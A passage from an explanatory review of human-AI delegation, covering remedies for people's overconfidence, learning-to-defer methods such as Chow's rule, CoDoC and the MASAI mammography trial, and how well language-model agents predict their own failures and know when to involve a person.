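This experiment also measured people's confidence on each loan, which matters most when deciding what to delegate. With the explanation, confidence averaged 61% on the harder loans, which people in a preliminary test had judged correctly only 46% of the time. It averaged 66% on the easier loans, where people in that test had been right 81% of the time. The gap in confidence was about 5 points with the explanation and 2 without it, compared with a 34-point gap in accuracy. The explanation made people less confident overall but only slightly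 better at recognising hard loans.

The effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the person's own. They were helpful because these people had been overconfident. The same explanation might lead someone who underrates herself to delegate cases she should keep. If the AI had picked up accidental patterns in its data, people could lose confidence in their own method even when it was better than the AI's.

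### Showing where the machine is weak

People can know how well an AI performs on average and still know little about which cases it gets wrong. A lesson can help with this. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, a brief session taught people that a model's accuracy can vary between kinds of data, which reduced their overreliance on the model for unfamiliar data.

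A machine can also display its confidence in each case before the person chooses whether to delegate. In the photograph experiments, deferral reached 87% accuracy because the machine used its confidence scores to select which photographs to pass to people. If people had seen those scores and kept the same photographs for themselves, they should have done about as well, without needing to know which photographs they themselves found hard.

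But people don't follow such displays that closely. The online fact-checkers who saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement overruled the model too often when it was confident. Their results don't isolate the effect of showing confidence, because the probability that a statement is true also reveals the model's answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference, but almost all of their evidence comes from experiments on advice. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people see the AI's confidence but not its answer. Displaying confidence also doesn't help when that confidence is uninformative, as it was for the language model that judged suspicious transcripts.

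### Changing the moment of choice

Some remedies change what people do when they are about to use the machine, without changing what they know. The most restrictive is to take the choice away, as in the photograph experiments that enforced the rule "delegate when unsure".

Gentler versions make people stop and think. In work cited by He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues made people ask for an AI's advice, decide before seeing it, or wait for it. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

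In *SCAN*, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026) propose that people sort their tasks before giving any to an AI. "Substitute" tasks are those a person couldn't do even with expert guidance but an AI could. "Complement" tasks are those the person could do alone, so they can check the AI's work. "Aid" tasks are those where the person has some of the knowledge and the AI supplies the rest. "Non-negotiable" tasks, such as mentoring and personnel decisions, need another person's judgement or accountability. This is a sensible way to think about a week's work, but it relies on people knowing what they can and can't do. A mistake would matter most with substitute tasks, because the person couldn't check the result.

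*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to build such reflection into the software. In the study, 297 online workers wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client's company. For the first brief, about half of the participants had a *metacognitive scaffold*, a set of on-screen controls that made them plan before the AI wrote anything. They first specified the message, reader, desired outcome and scope. The software then offered ways to break up the work, including possible lines of analysis and points to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

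The scaffold improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, as scored by another language model, GPT-5.4. Human raters scored 117 of the 594 briefs. Ten of these served to calibrate GPT-5.4's scoring, and on the other 107 the scaffold's advantage was larger, at 0.44 points. The human raters saw the original layout, and the scaffolded briefs had more headings, which may explain part of the difference. The advantage lasted into the second brief, at 0.07 points by GPT-5.4's scores and 0.43 by the human ratings. People who had used the scaffold also gave the AI clearer instructions the second time.

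The first brief took 28 minutes with the scaffold and 16 without it. People using the scaffold also reported a higher mental load, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful, even though they produced better work. After the scaffold was removed, both groups took about 11 minutes on the second brief.

People can easily skip an optional tool that feels unhelpful. For the second brief, 40% of participants copied much of the task description into the chat instead of writing their own instructions, even though there were bonuses for the best briefs. The share was 37% among those who had used the scaffold and 44% among the rest.

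Everyone in this experiment used the AI for both briefs, so the results can't show whether planning helps people choose what to delegate. They are evidence about the next step, telling the AI what the work requires.

### How large are the gains?

| Remedy | Effect on confidence | Effect on use of the AI | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on one's own errors (He and colleagues) | Estimates closer to real scores, perhaps partly by chance | No significant change | No significant change |
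| Explaining the AI's logic to estate agents (*Knowing (Not) to Know*) | Overestimate fell from 43 to 29 points | Delegation rose from 41% to 54% | Average error fell by 45% |
| Explaining the AI's logic to finance workers (*Knowing (Not) to Know*) | Overestimate fell from 12 to 4 points | Delegation rose from 54% to 59% | Accuracy rose by 2.8 points |
| Enforcing "delegate when unsure" (Fügener and colleagues) | People stated higher certainty | Delegation rose from 13% to 34% | Accuracy rose by 2.7 points |
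| Planning before the AI writes (Kewenig and colleagues) | Not tested for individual decisions | Clearer instructions on the next task | Quality rose by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 |

Remedies that raised accuracy usually did so by about three percentage points. The estate agents improved far more, but they had far more room to improve, since only about one in nine of their own predictions was accurate without the explanation.

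In several of these experiments, people could have done as well or better by leaving every decision to the machine. The estate agents' error would have fallen by a further €70,000. The people answering logic questions got 57% right over both sets, but would have got 67% if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. Even with the enforced rule, people sorting photographs only matched the machine alone. When the machine is this much better on average, almost anything that makes people delegate more will raise accuracy, even if they are no better at choosing which cases to delegate. A harder test would use a machine that is no better than the people overall, so that they could gain only by choosing the right cases.

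Most of the evidence comes from online workers, including all of it for the tutorial, the enforced rule and the planning scaffold. The workshop has been tried only on students. The finance workers knew something about lending, but they too took part through an online marketplace. The estate agents, whom the researchers reached through industry partners, are the closest to professionals doing their own job. But they made their four choices in a session of about 12 minutes, with no client waiting for the answer.

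## How does a machine decide which cases to pass to a person?

An organisation can let the machine decide which cases to pass to a person, instead of helping people delegate better. In the photograph experiments, a simulation of this approach reached 87% accuracy when the choice was based only on the machine's confidence and people's average accuracy. A better rule would also depend on which cases people find hard and what their time costs.

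### Chow's rule

The classic rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine may decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty of c, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example in which c is 0.2. The machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so the probabilities need to be accurate only near the two cut-offs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off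 for each kind of answer.

Chow's fixed cost treats every refusal alike, as if whoever picks up the case always does equally well. But a radiologist makes mistakes too, and more of them on some scans than on others. The rule for a fallible person is therefore to defer when:

machine's expected error > person's expected error + cost of asking

Suppose the radiologist is right on 90% of the scans in question, and the hospital would accept up to 20 extra referrals to avoid one wrong decision. Each referral then counts as 0.05 of an error, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the machine is 80% confident, its expected error is 0.20, so it should defer. If it is 88% confident, its expected error is 0.12, so it should keep the scan. The radiologist is still slightly more accurate, but her advantage of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.05 added for asking her. The two options are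 equal at 85% confidence.

The machine has to use the person's expected error on cases like the one it is deciding. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on a rare type without pigment. A doctor may be even worse at recognising that type. If the model is right on 70% of these cases and the doctor on 60%, the expected loss is 0.45 for deferring and 0.30 for answering, so the model should answer even though it is unsure.

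*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule in terms of expected loss, so the rule can also give more weight to worse errors. If a missed cancer again counts as ten false alarms, clearing a scan with a 3% chance of cancer has an expected loss of 0.3 false alarms. The machine should therefore pass the scan to a person if a referral counts as less than 0.3 false alarms, even though the scan is 97% likely to be clear.

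### Learning when to defer

Nobody knows in advance how likely the radiologist is to misread a particular scan. *Learning to defer* means training a machine to compare its own chance of error with the person's, using past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer. Madras and colleagues introduced the term for a model that can either predict or pass. They proved that this approach reduces to a rule like Chow's when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

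The simplest approach is to train one model to read scans and another to predict when the radiologist is right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a single model to do both. An ordinary mammogram model scores "cancer" and "no cancer" and picks the answer with the higher score. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as a third answer with its own score, and it counts as right whenever the radiologist is right.

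Ideally, training would minimise the number of mistakes the team makes. But training adjusts the model in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A count of mistakes rarely gives that direction, because a small adjustment usually changes no decision and so leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag also note that this count is computationally hard to minimise.

Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag first convert the three scores into shares that add up to 100%. For each past case, the loss is then:

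−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer")

The model learns from every case as it would in ordinary training. The second term applies only when the person was right, and it trains the model to give "defer" a higher score.

Suppose a certain kind of scan has an 80% chance of showing no cancer and a 20% chance of showing cancer, and the radiologist reads 90% of such scans correctly. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "no cancer", "cancer" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.9, or 42%, 11% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the machine passes the scan to the radiologist. If the radiologist were right on only 70% of these scans, the shares would be 47%, 12% and 41%, and the machine would answer "no cancer". The machine therefore defers when the radiologist is more likely to be right than its own best answer. This version ignores the cost of asking the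 radiologist, but the same method can include it. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, writes the cost of deferral as a multiple of the person's error plus a fixed charge.

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the team's actual mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. No real system has either, but consistency still matters because a loss without it can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted Madras and colleagues' loss, which is not consistent, to a set of photographs, the model learned never to defer.

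When a machine can choose among many people, a consistent loss doesn't guarantee good training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* finds that several consistent losses train poorly when experts duplicate one another, and can suppress a specialist whose skill is rarely needed.

In their main test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person who recognised some of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. Training a single model instead of two separate ones raised the team's accuracy by about one percentage point on average. But with only 2,000 training images, the team scored 70% instead of 62%, partly because one model needs fewer examples than two.

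### Why the best model for a team can be worse alone

When a person will handle some of the cases, a model can be trained to do well on the rest instead of on all of them. Suppose half of a hospital's scans show dense breast tissue, and the radiologist reads 95% of those correctly. The hospital sends her all the dense scans and can choose between two models for the others.

| Model | Dense scans | Other scans | Accuracy alone | Team's accuracy |
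|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to work alone | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Trained for the team | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |

A hospital that bought its software by comparing stand-alone accuracy would choose the first model, which is the wrong one for the team.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this idea on 200 simulated data sets with two groups of cases, one of which the person handled as well as possible. The model was too simple to fit both groups. When training ignored the cases that the person got right, the team scored 6.4 percentage points higher than with separately trained models (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). The advantage disappeared when training gave those cases even half weight. A large model with plenty of data can learn both groups, so it should gain less from specialising.

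Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, found a similar effect when the machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision. They trained one model to agree with people where people are confident and another to be accurate where people are unsure, and switched between them. Each model alone was less accurate than a standard model, but together they raised the team's accuracy by up to 9%. The test simulated how people respond to advice, using real data on accuracy and confidence, so it is weaker evidence than a trial in which people make the final decisions.

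Specialisation is risky when the person is unavailable. If the radiologist is ill and the hospital lets the second model read every scan, the model will misread 40% of the dense ones.

A team can also be less fair than either of its members. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The gap between the two rates was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 points for a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. When the more confident party decided, the gap was 45 points. This can happen if the machine passes on the tweets it would wrongly flag from one group but keeps those from the other. Their own method did not do much better, so anyone who cares about fairness has to measure it in the team's final decisions.

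### Learning about the people who will answer

Training a machine to defer requires people's answers to past cases, and experts' answers are expensive. Mozannar and Sontag tried to do it with human answers for only 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when people would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing answers in the larger set. The resulting team of machine and person was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a typical person alone. The machine classified about half of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of them right.

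*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers, instead of training a deferral model. If the set is ambiguous, the case goes to the expert whose record suggests they can best tell those answers apart. This approach matched or beat trained systems when data were scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer expert answers.

A rule for passing cases to one radiologist may not suit a newly hired one. The usual remedy is to have the newcomer answer a small set of cases first. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses such answers to predict how the newcomer would answer many other cases, and trains the deferral system on those predictions. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) improved on earlier methods by up to 28% (relative) on four sets of medical images, with people who were absent from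 the training data.

These methods work best when newcomers resemble the people in the training data. According to *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, they can fail otherwise because existing systems tie what they learn about skill to particular categories. If most people in training were good at recognising fractures, a system may learn to pass fracture cases to newcomers, even one whose strength is pneumonia. The paper proposes a design that cannot rely on categories in this way.

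*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) matches each newcomer to a group of people who make similar mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer. It then combines the newcomer's answer with the machine's on every case, which may correct more errors than deferral does but doesn't save people any time.

### Tired people and long queues

The same person's accuracy can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy scans in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A machine designed on the assumption that their accuracy is constant would keep passing them the same kinds of scan even as it fell.

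Mou and colleagues built a system that decides which cases to pass to a person using that person's recent results and how accuracy usually changes over a session. They tested it on simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real online workers labelling photographs. The person and machine together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

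Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points, and a simpler version with a separate rule for each position in the session did about as well. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by following a timetable. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues also found gains on chest X-rays, but in that experiment they had deliberately exaggerated a simulated radiologist's fatigue, so the size of those gains is weak evidence of what to expect in a real clinic.

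Deferring cases can itself tire the person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats each deferral as using up some of the person's capacity. Its simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then declines as cases accumulate. The system has to balance the benefit of deferring a doubtful case now against the fatigue it adds for later cases. An organisation can also set a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the person. The system beat existing methods at every division of the workload tested, but the simulated people made mistakes at random, regardless of how difficult the image was. Real people tire on hard cases and get more of them wrong, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

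The penalty for deferring a case also depends on the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) objects that research on deferral usually treats this penalty as fixed, although every extra case delays the ones behind it. In the earlier example, the penalty was 0.15 and the machine passed on a scan when it was 80% confident. Suppose the radiologist finishes one scan per time slot and each slot that a scan spends in the queue adds 0.01 to the penalty. A scan that joins nine others spends ten slots there, which raises the penalty to 0.25, so the machine should keep the scan. The penalty is higher still if more scans are coming, because they will wait longer too.

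*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for such a queue. The machine defers a case when its expected error outweighs the referral plus all the future delay the referral causes, so it keeps more cases as the queue grows. The system also has to learn how accurate the machine is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the cases it passes on. An early run of lucky answers could make the machine look reliable at some level of confidence. The system would then stop deferring those cases and get no more data to correct its estimate. To avoid this, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough evidence accumulates. But the paper assumes that the experts are always right, so the system never has to estimate their accuracy.

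The machine's estimate of the person's ability can have the same problem. Mou and colleagues point out that a system which rarely defers to a tired radiologist can't detect when she has recovered. Passing her an occasional case as a check would solve this but slightly reduce accuracy.

When several people are available, the machine must also choose whom to ask. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) predicts each person's answer from their past mistakes, then consults only a low-cost group whose answers are likely to help. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns each person's strengths during the work and keeps everyone within a long-run workload limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) allows people to join and leave.

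### Unfamiliar cases

All of these rules depend on the machine's estimate of its own error, which can be wrong on unfamiliar data. If a new scanner produces images unlike those the machine has seen and its confidence falls, as it should, the machine will pass on more scans. *Operating Imperfect AI* points out that the demand for people then rises just when there may not be enough of them. If the machine's confidence does not fall, it will keep scans that it misreads, and staff will not see a growing queue that could alert them to the problem.

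Even when perfect allocation between people and a machine would greatly improve accuracy, a deferral rule may capture none of that gain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People were right on 62.5% and a language model on 65.3%, while perfect allocation would have reached 78.0%. The researchers fitted rules for choosing between the answers on some of the items and tested them on the rest, including two sets of a kind not used in the fitting. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of human answer, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the more accurate of the two alone. These rules relied on language models' confidence, which is a weak signal, so the test may understate what deferral can achieve.

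### CoDoC: deferral from past readings

Breast-cancer screening suits deferral well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that many programmes have two radiologists read every scan independently, although most scans show no sign of cancer and the programmes are short of radiologists.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a deferral system from Google researchers. CoDoC works with a hospital's existing diagnostic model and does not retrain it. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, not the scan itself.

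CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the model or clinicians are more accurate at each score. Suppose clinicians were right on 88% of scans with scores between 0.2 and 0.7 and the model on 78%, while the model was more accurate outside that range. CoDoC would pass the scans in that range to clinicians and let the model decide the rest. This resembles the method that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used for fact-checking.

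On past scans from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with a third to settle disagreements, without missing a larger share of cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models.

Like the 87% for photographs, these figures are calculated from readings of an ordinary mix of cases, and clinicians might do better or worse on the doubtful scans alone. CoDoC also treats all scans with the same score alike, even if clinicians are better at reading dense breasts and the model is better at reading others. But it is simple enough that a hospital can recalculate the range from its own records whenever its software or patients change.

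### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest field evidence comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the commercial software Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* describes.

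This is a cautious form of deferral, since the machine never clears a scan by itself and decides only whether a scan gets a second reading. It still follows the logic of the extended Chow rule, because a second reader is unlikely to change the result of a low-risk scan enough to justify her time.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading compared with standard reading |
|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 (29% more) |
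| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower, not statistically significant |
| Sensitivity | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| Specificity | 98.5% in both groups |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives these as the latest published figures. Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

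Workload fell by about as much as expected under the rule. If standard reading takes two readings per scan, a 44% reduction leaves about 1.1 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader.

The gain in detection was less clear at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

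Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The position paper argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. Interval cancers are a better check, because fewer should appear later if screening finds dangerous tumours earlier. They fell by 12%, but this could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. There is therefore strong evidence that the Swedish programme could safely cut its reading work by nearly half, but weaker evidence that the change will save lives.

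Deferral alone probably does not explain the extra cancers, because sending most scans to one reader instead of two removes chances to find a tumour. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. MASAI thus combined deferral with advice, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The same paper describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This can catch cancers both radiologists missed, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

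The score is a better guide to the cancers that radiologists find than to those they miss. In Norwegian screening data, the software version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the time, so a second reader would not necessarily have found them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. An update can change which women get a second reader even when the rule stays the same, so a programme needs to check its cut-off with each update.

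### When the machine assigns the work

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, the experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) mentioned earlier, the 196 participants did better and were more satisfied when an AI passed them work, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Receiving cases from a machine takes away some of a person's control over her work, so they might instead have resented it or put in less effort.

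The researchers attribute both improvements to higher self-efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can do the task. This is plausible, but the improvements could instead have caused the higher self-efficacy. A machine that passes people the cases they are good at will raise their accuracy even if they work as before, and people who are doing well tend to feel capable.

The result may also depend on which cases the machine passes on. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty may pass on cases that people find hard too, which could lower their confidence. A rule that also predicts where people do well should be more accurate and do less harm to their confidence. The experiment can't show how a radiologist would feel after months of reading only the scans the machine was unsure about, but it suggests that an employer who uses such a system has little to gain by hiding it from staff.

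## Do language-model agents know when to involve a person?

A mammogram model makes one decision per scan, so a deferral rule has to check its confidence only once. A *language-model agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a database, to carry out a job through a long series of actions. Suppose the hospital asks one to rewrite the software that sends recall letters. The agent reads the old program, changes several files, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. It could involve a person before it starts, at any step, or at the end.

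To decide when to involve a person, an agent needs to judge how likely it is to get the whole job right. If a job takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of going right, and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds 67% of the time. An agent that put each step at 99% would expect to succeed 82% of the time, so an error of one point per step becomes an error of 15 points overall. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic. Still, a model that is well calibrated on short questions can be badly calibrated on long jobs.

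Asking also imposes more on people than deferring does. A radiologist expects the deferred scans, whereas an agent's question interrupts someone doing other work. Often the agent lacks a fact rather than a skill. The hospital may want letters to go out "promptly" without having written down how many days that means. If only a manager knows the number, a more capable agent can't work it out either.

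### Reading a language model's confidence

The simplest method, *stated confidence*, is to ask the model to rate how sure it is as a number. This works with any model and can cover a whole plan, but the model generates the number like any other text, and the number may have little to do with how often the model is right.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers per question, but their teams gained almost nothing from routing questions by confidence. Running an agent on a job 20 times costs 20 times as much as running it once. It is also unclear what counts as agreement, since two programs can differ in every line and both work.

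Researchers with access to a model's internals can read the probability it gave to its answer. They can also train a probe, which is a predictor that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes detect errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't reveal. But training a probe requires past cases with known outcomes, and most users of commercial models can't see the internal activity.

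An agent's track record is easier to get. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) combined an agent's stated confidence, weighted at 60%, with its past success rate on that kind of task, weighted at 40%. The combined score was off by about 5 percentage points on easy tasks and 13 on hard ones. The agents passed work to each other, not to people, but a hospital could use the same kind of score to decide when an agent should call a person.

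### Do agents foresee their own failures?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then offered each model nine work contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too much work. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became pickier and earned considerably more, though they had barely improved at telling good contracts from bad ones. Like the reader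 in the earlier example whose confidence never fell below 90%, they could already tell the two apart to a useful degree and needed a stricter cut-off.

Results are worse on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished code. In another version, the reviewer had to look for bugs before estimating. In the table, a discrimination of 50% is equivalent to chance.

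| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted after ordinary review | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after ordinary review | Discrimination after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the discrimination columns could all be noise, but the values are notably low. The reviewers learned almost nothing about whether the finished code worked by reading it.

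The bug hunt lowered the estimates, which brought them closer to the true success rates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them by about the same amount on good and bad code. Anyone with a record of past results could make that correction without running a bug hunt, and would get better calibration. Kaddour and colleagues cut the average calibration error to 1 point by adjusting the ordinary estimates, compared with 30 points with the bug hunt. But such an adjustment can't show which jobs need a person.

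An agent's confidence partway through a job is no better at showing when to involve a person. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and fell about as far on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, on a different set of tasks, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second copy that observed the work. In either case, a rule such as "call a person when confidence drops" would have worked badly.

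All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones solve far more. Solving more will by itself reduce their overconfidence, but it won't help them tell which jobs will fail. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the jobs they would complete from those they would fail, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

### What users think the model knows

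Even a model with useful confidence has to communicate it to the user. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's answers to questions, each with a short explanation, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers.

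People overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem for agents, which tend to finish a job with a fluent report of everything they did.

The researchers also had the models write explanations worded to convey low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A phrase such as "I am not sure" can therefore convey some of the information a probability would, provided the phrase is tied to an internal signal of how likely the model is to be right.

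The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long superseded. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers would overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions, so the overestimate was probably smaller in everyday use. The problem with explanation length doesn't depend on how the questions were chosen.

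### Sharing a maze

An agent may also need to recognise when the person is better placed to act. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a maze in which the researchers could control exactly how useful the person was.

The agent and the person each had a marker on a five-by-five grid, and the team won when either marker reached the exit. Only one marker could move per turn. On every turn, the model chose either to move its own marker or to give the person the turn, with or without a suggested direction. The person could ignore the suggestion. The model received a description of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own marker. The model was instructed to finish in as few turns as possible but was not told who was closer to the exit.

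In a third of the games, the agent started five moves from the exit and the person seven. In another third, both started five moves away, and in the rest, the agent started seven moves away and the person five. Before these games, each model attempted 50 mazes alone. The last three columns show how often the model's first decision was to involve the person.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
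|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models kept the move when the person had no advantage and usually handed it over when the person did. Command R, an older and much weaker model, involved the person more often when the routes were equally long than when the person's was shorter. Across all its games, it involved the person in 42.5% of first decisions, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging the two models by how often they involved the person would therefore wrongly rank Command R as the better collaborator.

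The capable models' lapses added few turns. When Qwen wrongly kept the first move, it nearly always handed over on the next turn, and its games in that condition averaged 5.18 turns, compared with a minimum of five.

No model handed over its first move without suggesting a direction. Li and colleagues describe this as keeping a role in the choice of direction. But the model could see the whole maze and the person couldn't, so withholding advice would have made no sense even for a model willing to give up control.

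The evidence is limited in other ways. The experiment had 480 games, 40 for each combination of model and starting position, and used ten mazes. Four of the authors played all the human parts. The 82.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol has a 95% interval from 60% to 100%. The experiment tested four models and only one was weak, so the link between ability and selectivity is only an association.

This selectivity is also narrow. The model had all the information it needed to compare the two routes, and the capable models showed that they can act on an advantage they can calculate. A model that can't find its way through a maze can't measure two paths through it either, so Command R's poor choices may be the same failure as its poor navigation. Unlike the programming experiments, the maze didn't require agents to judge whether their own work was wrong. The prompt also didn't identify the teammate as a human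 or set any penalty for interrupting one.

### Asking when information is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 programming and database tasks with deliberate gaps like the hospital's unexplained "promptly". Each task has three to five gaps that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing. Some facts are missing, some requests are ambiguous, and some instructions contradict each other. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

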